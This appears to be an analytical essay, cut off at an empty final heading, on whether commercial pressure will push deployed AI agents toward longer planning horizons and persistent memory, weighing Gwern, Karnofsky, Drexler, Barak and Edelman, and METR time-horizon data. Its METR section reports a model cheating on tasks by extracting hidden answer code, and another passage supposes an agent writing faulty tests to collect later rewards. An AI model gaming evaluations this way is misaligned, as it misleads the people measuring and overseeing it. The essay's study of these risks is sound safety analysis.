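# Will deployed AI systems be selected for long-horizon planning and persistent state?

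## What the forecast says and what would count as evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools to act and getting the result before it acts again. Most current agents use large language models, which take in text and produce text. Tools let agents run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. People use agents for software engineering, research and office work.

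Writers on AI safety have long forecast that the market will push deployed AI systems to plan further ahead and to have their state wiped less often, because finishing long tasks without help is worth money. A system that forgets everything after each job, and aims at nothing beyond it, is fairly easy to correct, because a person can change the instructions and restart it. A system that carries beliefs and aims from week to week is harder to correct, which is why the forecast matters for safety. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that agents with lasting memory will pick up new beliefs on the job, and that some of those beliefs will change how the agents apply the values they got from training.

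### Three claims in one

The forecast bundles three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The payoff claim is that it is profitable to have AI systems do long tasks without human help. The essayist Gwern gave an early and full statement of it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that a human who must approve every step becomes the slowest part of the process, and that buyers want the result rather than advice on how to get it. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same claim about language models, arguing that the labs are trying to make AIs agentic because that makes business sense and users want it.

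The traits claim is that doing long tasks well favours longer planning horizons and fewer state resets. A planning horizon is how far ahead the outcomes a system aims for are. A state reset means restarting the model with an empty or fresh context window, which is the text it can read at one time. On memory, Herd compares today's agents to a knowledgeable office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the job. On planning, Soares says in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that AIs must be "robustly pursuing some targets" to do well on long tasks. This doesn't imply an indefinitely long planning horizon, because an agent can persistently pursue a target for a week without caring about what happens afterwards.

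The adoption claim is that deployed systems will therefore come to have both traits. One contributor to the forum thread *Why might general intelligences have long term goals* put this in terms of competition, predicting that organisations whose AIs have long-term goals will outperform those that leave such goals to their human staff. Evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a paper from September, describes deployed agents as still working within one context window and then stopping, so that a person has to carry information between episodes and start the next one. Two months later, Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) reported a resurgence of agents that keep information across sessions and act without direct supervision. These accounts are compatible, because the paper describes the usual arrangement and Anthropic describes a growing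 exception. Determining how fast that exception is growing would require usage figures.

### How an agent works, and what a reset erases

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works internally. Suppose that at one o'clock a developer asks such an agent to fix a bug that sometimes makes an online shop charge a customer twice.

The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, rules on when to ask permission, a description of the working folder and finally the developer's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it returns a request to search the code for the payment function. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which then requests a test run. The harness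 appends those results too, and the cycle repeats. By three o'clock the agent has ruled out two explanations, edited several files and found another fault that the original one had hidden. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, such as a report that the bug is fixed, and control returns to the developer.

The model itself retains nothing from one step to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls language models stateless, meaning that each call can draw only on what the model learned in training and what is in the context window. The model appears to work continuously because the harness resends the session, one continuous transcript of messages and tool calls, at every step.

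Bolin notes that the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, but that reusing earlier computation keeps the computation needed to run the model closer to linear, provided the start of the prompt stays exactly the same. An agent can also make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request and fill its context window. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the long transcript with a much shorter substitute so that the same session can continue.

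If the developer closes the session at three o'clock and opens a new one, the edited files are still on the disk. But unless someone took notes, the new session has no record of the two failed explanations, the reasons for the edits or the developer's remark that the payment company's test server is unreliable. The agent may well spend an hour on an explanation it ruled out in the old session. *FutureSim* (2026), a test in which agents forecast real events over many simulated days, reports this kind of failure even without a full reset. Agents put off taking notes, lost evidence to compaction and then repeatedly rediscovered the same information. The test's harness therefore forces a note-taking phase whenever a simulated day ends or the context window runs short.

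### Four places where state can live

Persistent state is information that survives a reset and shapes later behaviour. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) divides agent memory into internal and external stores, but the afternoon's bug fix requires a finer division.

| Place | In the bug fix | How long it lasts | Who can inspect or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Search results, test output, the developer's remarks | Until the session ends or compaction replaces it | The user can usually read the transcript and can end the session |
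| Notes and files | A list of explanations already ruled out | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Anyone with access to the folder or account, often including the agent |
| Outside environment | Changed code, a message to a colleague, a scheduled test | Until someone undoes it, which may be impossible | Whoever controls the other system |
| Weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) | General knowledge of payment code | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Whoever holds the weights, usually the developer; nobody can read them like a text |

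The last column simplifies what happens in practice. After Codex compacts a session, part of the replacement is encrypted, so the user can no longer read everything the agent is working from. Deletion can also be incomplete. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested what remains after a user asks a memory system to forget something, and found that removing the original record was not enough because summaries derived from it still contained the content. Deletion worked when it covered the summaries too.

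The outside environment is the easiest of the four places to overlook. Herd lists three kinds of memory that builders could adapt for agents: managing the context window, retrieving items from a store, and fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights. It does not list the environment, yet in software work the environment holds most of what the agent has achieved. An agent with no memory feature, started on a half-repaired program, will continue from that point. A reset clears the context window and leaves the other three places unchanged.

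### Task length, run time, time horizon, planning horizon

"Long-running" is a slippery word. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, counts at least three things that people in the trade mean by it. Four measures need keeping apart:

- Task length is how long a skilled person would need for the task.
- Run time is how long the agent itself works before it stops or a person steps in.
- Time horizon is a measure devised by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models: the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.
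- Planning horizon, as above, is how far ahead the outcomes lie that a system's choices aim at.

If a skilled engineer would need twelve hours to fix the double-charging bug and the agent works on it from one o'clock to five, the task length is twelve hours and the run time is four. This is consistent with METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If the model's time horizon is also twelve hours, it has roughly an even chance of completing test tasks of this length. The planning horizon is still unknown, because the agent may have made every choice with no aim beyond getting the tests to pass at five.

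An assistant that sorts someone's mail every morning for a year is a different case. Anthropic points out that "always-on" describes what the user experiences, while the agent is inactive most of the time and runs for short stretches. The mail assistant's tasks and runs take minutes, but its notes last the year. It has persistent state without long tasks, and perhaps without planning more than a few hours ahead. A year of mornings also doesn't add up to one long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split them among a thousand workers. Its typical multi-hour task is much more like the bug, since it involves repeatedly debugging a complex system, and each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what the earlier attempts were.

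Planning horizon is the hardest of the four to determine, because neither the length of training tasks nor the resets between them fix it. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the span of time over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences, and shows that a model's goals can extend beyond that span. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes may learn to want gold coins over all time, since both goals can earn the same reward. Developers might also lengthen the horizon on purpose, by quickly rewarding actions that seem likely to raise a company's profits years later.

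### Who does the selecting

"Selection" here means the combined effect of training, product design, purchases and user settings on which AI traits become common. Developers select through training when they reward a model for finishing certain tasks. If those tasks take hours, training strengthens the traits that help a model work for that long.

Companies select through product defaults. An early version of Codex compacted a conversation only when the user typed a command. A later version does so automatically once the conversation passes a set length, so sessions that would once have hit the limit now continue without anyone deciding that they should.

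Customers select through purchases, and some want persistent systems while others don't want their data kept. Anthropic says that its customers have begun asking how to build always-on agents into their own products. OpenAI keeps each Codex request stateless partly to serve customers who have opted out of data retention. Users select through settings. A developer can change the rules on when Codex must ask for approval in the middle of a session, so how long the same model works without stopping may vary from a few minutes to several hours.

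The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they differ in survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit the differences. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI development in a competitive economy meets all three and will therefore produce selfish systems that seek dominance. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that the minimal conditions may hold but think the conclusion does not follow, because engineers foresee some of the effects of their changes, redesign in large leaps and borrow freely from rival products. They argue that domestication is a better comparison, since breeders can choose docility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise holds that people select AI for usefulness, which favours systems that flatter users over systems that seek dominance.

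This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't refute the forecast about planning and memory, because a breeder might want both. It does change the expected pattern. A company can copy a competitor's memory feature in one release and withdraw it from every user in the next, so the trait could spread or vanish far faster than inheritance would allow.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises in an open environment. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test complex systems only by their outward behaviour and will tend to miss rare catastrophic failures. The same limit applies to planning horizons, since a developer who picks the model that fixes the most bugs learns little about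 whether its choices aim at results that day or next year.

Human control of the breeding is also not guaranteed to last. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which systems get computing resources, even as AIs increasingly design their successors. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test for when a deployment can evolve enough to need special controls.

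### Observations for and against

The traits claim has two rows in the table below because its two halves need different evidence. An intervention is a correction, approval or new instruction that a person gives during a task.

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Customers pay more for agents that finish longer tasks with fewer interventions | Firms get the same value by cutting long jobs into short steps that a person checks |
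| Traits: state | The same model does better on long tasks when it keeps its context or notes | Fresh starts do as well or better |
| Traits: planning | Models trained on long tasks give up present gains for results after the task ends, without instructions to do so | Success on long tasks rises while choices stay indifferent to anything after the task |
| Adoption | Memory and long runs are on by default, users leave them on, and their share of all use grows | Companies cap runs, users switch memory off, and always-on agents remain a niche |

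Rising time horizons and product launches are popular evidence, but both are weaker than they look. A rising time horizon shows what models can do, not what anyone deploys. It may not even bear on memory, since Herd suggests that METR's tasks may happen to need little of it. A product launch shows only that a company hopes for demand.

Resets and persistent state also need separate scores. Suppose a harness wipes the context window every hour but has the agent read good notes after each wipe. Resets have become more frequent, but more information survives them. The forecast as originally worded would be wrong about such a system, but the safety concern behind it would remain, because beliefs can build up in the notes just as they can in a transcript.

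Observers will most easily fool themselves about planning horizons. Suppose the bug-fixing agent, at ten to five, writes a careful note for tomorrow's session. It may be trying to improve tomorrow's result, or it may be following an instruction in its prompt to write notes. To tell which, a tester would have to remove the instruction, set up the task so that writing a note makes today's result worse, and see whether the agent still writes one.

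## The economic argument for agents and the case against it

The economic argument for agents developed as a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who thought that advanced AI didn't have to be an agent. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argued against recommending it, partly because the institute assumed that a powerful AI would act in the world and never explained why it couldn't simply give advice.

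### Tools that only advise

Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then shows the user that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Because programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, he thought tools should be the "default picture" of advanced AI. A tool for the double-charging bug would print a proposed fix, and the developer would apply it, run the tests and type in the results.

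One objection is that a tool has to gather information, and gathering information is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and, if more data would help, tells the user what to collect and why. He expected people to loosen this rule over time, letting a program skip particular review steps once those steps were clearly working as intended.

If he is right, most products will advise by default, and where they do act, users will stop requiring approval for one kind of action at a time, after the product has built a good record. Codex is evidence against the first prediction because it edits files and runs commands itself. Researchers can test the second with records of when users turn on automatic approval and how much experience they had by then.

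A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* thought automation normally moves toward less human input. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible, often as a daemon, a program that runs continuously in the background. He added that it had taken many errors to learn to do this without making a mess.

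None of this concerns planning horizon. A tool could display a fifty-year investment plan for a pension fund, and an agent could carry out a plan that ends in two seconds. A daemon also doesn't need much memory, since a program that deletes old log files every night can run for ten years without learning anything.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, withdrew his earlier guess that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI researchers shared the institute's worries. His longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds the technical reason that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools. His change of mind is weak evidence about the market, though,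 because it came mostly from finding that the experts had no strong counterargument.

### Gwern's economic half: the slowest step

Gwern answered the tool proposal in 2016 with an argument in two halves. The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person's approvals take up a fraction *h* of the total time and the AI's work takes up the rest. If the AI becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

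1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*, however fast the AI gets. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

Suppose the agent works on the bug fix for four hours and waiting for approvals adds one. If the agent were ten times faster, the total would fall from five hours to an hour and 24 minutes, and waiting for approvals would take up more than two thirds of it. So as the agent gets faster, removing the person who approves its work saves a larger share of the total time.

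Gwern also argues that people eventually make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Players now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

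Chess is a favourable case for this argument because nobody disputes who won. In the shop's payment code, the developer's approval also conveys what she wants, for instance that the fix mustn't touch the refund rules, and an agent wouldn't learn that by getting better at coding. Amdahl's law is also of limited use here, because it bounds how quickly one job can finish, and a developer with ten agents can review one job while the other nine continue. Waiting for her review then slows the overall work little until there are more jobs to review than she can keep up with.

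If the economic half of Gwern's argument is right, AI systems will need human approval less often as models improve, and products that complete tasks will outsell products that only give advice. It doesn't follow that these systems will plan further ahead. Gwern's clearest example, the trading program, may look only seconds ahead, and firms remove people from its decisions so that it can act sooner.

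### Gwern's capability half: choosing what to learn from

Gwern gives more weight to the second half, which holds that choosing its own actions makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. His short proof is that an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so it does as well as the tool where actions don't help and better where they do. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and "a distant enough horizon to pay for the exploration". An agent that explores gives up some immediate benefit to learn something it can use later, so later benefits have to count toward its objective.

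A system that can choose which examples to learn from may need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the cut-off on a risk scale from 0 to 1 above which a payment is fraudulent. If it gets labelled payments at random, it needs on the order of a thousand to place the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose which payment to ask about, it asks about one in the middle, rules out half the scale and repeats on the remaining half, and ten questions are enough. In general, for an error of ε, the number of examples falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), a result Gwern cites for a toy problem of this kind.

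Gwern finds the same advantage when a system chooses which parts of an input to attend to, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design a neural network. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore tactics and positions missing from the human games. By contrast, a dataset of random robot arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a system that can't try out its own best guess has nothing to learn from.

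If this half of the argument is right about current products, a coding agent that picks its own searches and tests will beat the same model working from a fixed bundle of files, and products will let models decide how long to work on a problem. Memory is one more resource for the system to control. The networks with external memory that Gwern discusses build up a store as they work on each problem. They show that state is useful during a task, but leave open whether any of it should be kept after a reset. The planning horizon only needs to be long enough for exploration to improve the result, which takes ten questions in the fraud example.

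The 2023 forum thread *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* compared Karnofsky's and Gwern's predictions with what had happened since. The opening post credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but judged that Gwern was winning because companies were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could. One reply described a language model in a robot body that is told to fill a cauldron. The writer expected it to do so without flooding the room, and to stop if asked. Such a robot would be an agent by anyone's definition, but its planning horizon would be only a few minutes.

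### Drexler: many services, no single agent

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that agents are useful products but denies that anyone has a compelling reason to build a general, self-improving one. He argues that people value AI for particular results, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single result requires every competence. He concludes that developers could meet all demands with a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

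Drexler claims that services can be coordinated without behaving like a single agent, either individually or collectively. In the example of the shop's payment software, one service reads complaints and opens tickets, another looks for the cause, another writes a fix and another tests it. Each stops when it has delivered its result, but together they could maintain the software for years.

This seems right about aims, since none of the four services needs a goal that concerns how the software is doing next year. It is less reassuring about state, because the tickets, code and test logs give the whole system persistent state even if each service starts fresh every time. Drexler warns that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for research into how to avoid it. He also thinks it possible or even likely that people will build agents with open-ended goals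 such as making money. This is a large concession, because many owners would want such an agent even if the economy doesn't need one.

Drexler's argument about memory contradicts the forecast. He lists restarting a system from a saved checkpoint among the ways to control what information it retains, so careful builders would want resets. He also argues that learning works better when it is centralised than when each machine learns separately. A fleet of *N* self-driving cars that pools its data has several advantages over a car that learns only from its own trips. It gathers experience *N* times as fast, it divides costs such as training among *N* cars, and the developer can test each update before releasing it.

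If Drexler is right, AI products should improve mainly through new releases that developers train on pooled experience, and individual copies should carry little from one job to the next. But pooling helps only with lessons that many customers share. Knowing that one payment company's test server is unreliable is very useful to one customer but useless to most others, and saving such a fact in a local note costs less than training a model on it.

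Drexler distinguishes fast decisions from far-reaching ones. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, a competitor who keeps people in the loop may lose, so people hand control to machines. Long-range strategy leaves time to deliberate, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can equally well suggest excellent options for people to choose from. US nuclear strategy took decades to plan and revise, yet it provides for an immediate response. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep authority over long-range strategy, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

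Amdahl's law supports Drexler on this point. A week spent reviewing a five-year plan is less than half a percent of the plan's duration, so removing the reviewer saves almost no time. We should therefore expect products to run short, fast loops on their own and hand long-range choices back to a person. An agent that works all night on a ticket fits that prediction, but one that sets its own objectives for the coming quarter and sells well would be evidence against Drexler.

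### Barak and Edelman: foresight runs out

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt that only such systems will be powerful, and that a company using only AIs with short-term goals would therefore fall badly behind. They compare a firm with AI engineers and a human chief executive to one run entirely by AI, and see no good reason to expect the second to do better.

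Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge its product on its own merits when it arrives, as they can with a bridge design or software that meets given requirements. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, involves planning over long periods, great complexity and many other actors. Short-term AI in this sense may drive cars and execute trades without asking anyone, and it might also work on one program for a week, reading its own notes each day. Much of the forecast could therefore come true without contradicting Barak and Edelman.

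Barak and Edelman give two main reasons. The first is that extra intelligence helps less as the horizon lengthens. A sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days much better than a simple one, but its advantage shrinks with each further day until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expect business and politics to be similar, and cite Swedish data on men's scores in army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2 above, but earned a third as much. If information-processing skill were the key to running companies, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, around three standard deviations above average.

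The weather comparison is persuasive about prediction. The Swedish data are less persuasive, because they show how boards choose among people within a fairly narrow range of ability and are little evidence of what a much larger advantage would be worth. The pay gap may even support the opposite conclusion, since it suggests that firms place a high value on good long-range decisions. One reader objected under the essay that engineering and science depend on long plans too, and that foresight about a program's overall structure can distinguish a great engineer from a good one. That objection matters for coding agents, because a fix that passes every test may make next year's changes harder, and nobody can grade that effect when the fix is delivered.

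The second reason comes from training. Suppose a system gets a reward only after *H* steps and has a probability *p* of making a fatal mistake at each step. It reaches the reward with probability (1 − *p*)^*H*, which falls exponentially as *H* grows. If *p* is 1%, the system succeeds in about 37% of runs of 100 steps but in only about one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps, so on the longer runs it almost never gets a success to learn from.

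By the same formula, a better model that makes fatal mistakes a tenth as often has a success rate of about 37% at 1,000 steps. Models that notice and repair their mistakes do better still, because few of those mistakes are then fatal. Developers can also reward intermediate results. Any given model still has a limit on how long a task it can reliably complete, but that limit rises as models improve, and developers can then train on longer tasks. The problem remains most severe in the real world, where Barak and Edelman apply it, because a failed attempt there has serious consequences and nobody can go back to an earlier point and try something else.

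Barak and Edelman also think that rewarding an AI system separately for each task in training would not teach it to trade one task against another. If it were trained this way, an AI software developer that writes the tests for its own future work would have learned no reason to accept a low reward today for a faulty test in order to collect easy rewards for weeks. They concede in a footnote that short training episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals anyway.

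They also argue that training will fix many of a system's fundamental capabilities and that learning on the job will add comparatively little. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens (short pieces of text) a year, while they expected future AIs to train on about a trillion. The worker would need 500,000 years to read that much (the essay gives five million, apparently a slip). Their conclusion is reasonable as a claim about general ability, but they undervalue memory for the same reason Drexler does with his fleet. The developer's remark about the test server is only a dozen tokens long, but no training set contains it.

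If Barak and Edelman are right, we should expect AI systems that work as engineers to sell long before ones that work as executives. Strong models would also outperform weak ones by a wide margin on coding tasks, but only by a narrow margin at running a business for months. A coding agent that writes its own tests would not do worse on its current task to make later ones easier.

Barak later told a reader who had pointed him to Gwern's essay that he wasn't arguing the position Gwern attacks. He agreed that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that humans needn't always be in the loop. He saw the question as one of specialisation. He said 99.9% of the computation behind a model such as GPT-4 goes into predicting existing text, because no one could run trillions of training steps by having a system act and then wait for a reward. He called the result an "intelligence forklift"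 and described whatever turns it into a chatbot or a trading agent as a light adapter. Another participant, who had argued earlier that predictors are very easy to turn into agents and that competition pushes companies to do it, answered that if this was all Barak meant, most people there already agreed.

The exchange narrows the dispute to the capability half of Gwern's argument, since he and Barak hardly differ on the economic half. Barak says that most of the intelligence comes from predicting static data, and Gwern says that the best systems choose what to learn from. How computation is divided within a system is weak evidence of its planning horizon, because a light adapter could still determine what the whole system aims for.

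### Carlsmith: three routes to planning

In an earlier report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. He gives three reasons to expect that people will build systems that plan this way.

His first reason is that agents are useful, since many tasks that people want done require planning. This is close to the economic half of Gwern's argument, and it also lacks measurements. As of July 2024, AI Impacts' wiki page *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* was still a single sentence saying that such systems will probably often be commercially desirable. How long a run can be and still be worth its cost depends on how often it fails and how much it costs to check. If this argument is right, companies will pay extra for products that plan where tasks branch unpredictably,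 and will keep using fixed scripts where they don't.

Carlsmith's next reason is that, with the techniques available, general agents might be the easiest thing to build, even for customers who want something narrower. Karnofsky's remark about reinforcement learning is a version of this argument. If it is right, we should expect companies to sell one general agent with different instructions for invoices, code and customer complaints, whereas Drexler would expect separate specialised systems. Customers might then get more planning ability than the job requires, without having asked for it.

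Planning may also arise as a by-product in systems trained for something else. Gwern says in a note that this risk seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. If planning does arise this way, it would appear in products that nobody designed as agents, such as a chatbot that steers a conversation over several turns towards a result the user didn't request.

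All three routes lead to planning, but none determines how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that plans its next forty tool calls meets Carlsmith's definition as fully as one that plans a decade ahead. Soares tries to address this by claiming that success on long tasks goes together with wanting things.

### Which premises reach beyond autonomy

| Premise | Trait it concerns | Direction |
|---|---|---|
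| Proven steps need no review (Karnofsky) | Autonomy | More |
| Approvals become the slowest step (Gwern) | Autonomy | More |
| Choosing data and computation improves results (Gwern) | Autonomy; horizon and state within one task | More |
| Planning is useful, easy to build or a by-product (Carlsmith) | Autonomy; planning of unspecified length | More |
| Composed services need not act as one agent (Drexler) | Planning horizon | Shorter |
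| People have time to review strategy (Drexler) | Autonomy and planning horizon | Less autonomy over long-range choices |
| Pooled learning beats individual learning (Drexler) | Persistent state | Less |
| Foresight runs out, and rewards fade over many steps (Barak and Edelman) | Planning horizon | Shorter |
| Training supplies most of a system's ability (Barak and Edelman) | Persistent state | Less |

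Nearly all the premises in the table that favour agents are about autonomy, and any that mention horizon or state concern only the current task. The premises about long horizons or lasting memory come from the critics and count against agents. A reader could accept everything Gwern and Carlsmith say about incentives and still expect a market full of agents that work alone for an afternoon, deliver the result, and keep no memory of the task.

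The forecast requires two further premises. Selection for long-horizon planning requires some valuable work whose results arrive late and which nobody can divide into parts worth grading early. Selection for persistent state requires that what an agent learns on one job be useful on the next, and that keeping it cost less than relearning it. Herd's comparison with an amnesiac office worker is an argument for the second premise but not the first, since an office worker with an excellent memory may still care about nothing beyond the end of the week.

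## How long a task AI can finish, and when a long run pays

Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so whether it is worth leaving one alone with a long task depends on how fast its success rate drops with task length and how much a failure costs. METR has published measurements of that drop since March 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time its own testers needed. Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and a program scores the results.

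METR fits a logistic curve to the scores, which slopes from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the curve crosses 50% at 4.9 hours and 80% at 49 minutes. A shop owner who wants the double-charging bug fixed at the first attempt has more use for the 80% figure.

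The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, 90 minutes to three hours long, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's measure is not run time, though people often mistake it for that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that tabulates METR's data, describes it as how long an AI system "can work independently", a reading METR rejects. Simply doing more work doesn't raise the figure either, under METR's rule about the thousand one-hour problems.

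Herd suggests that METR's tasks need little memory, which fits how they are designed. METR makes them self-contained to be fair to both people and agents, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours. Most real work draws on earlier conversations or familiarity with the code. Agents gain nothing on METR's tasks from remembering earlier jobs, so their horizons could rise for years even if they started every task with an empty context window.

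### From two seconds to a working week

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
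| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

The first three rows use METR's original tasks. The rows from GPT-4 to GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last three come from METR's data file as Metavert read it in October. Between January and October, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.

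The January revision increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models hadn't changed, so the choice of tasks accounts for much of the apparent speed-up.

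METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so the reading for Mythos Preview depends heavily on those few. For similar reasons, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour reading for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But she still thought it showed that her January forecast was too cautious. She had guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40.

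Cheating makes long time-horizon estimates even harder to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If METR counts cheating as failure, as it usually does, the model's horizon is about 11 hours. If it discards those attempts, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The problem extends beyond this model. Metavert cites a METR review from early 2026 that judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

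*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest results, in a 20 November update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the one-week figure may be off by a good deal.

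Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

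ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. If METR's human times are all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

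Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample. A biased sample would shift all the horizons together and leave the trend nearly intact. The objection to the tasks is more damaging, because a buyer wants to know how well an agent does the buyer's own work.

### Success on work that nobody designed as a test

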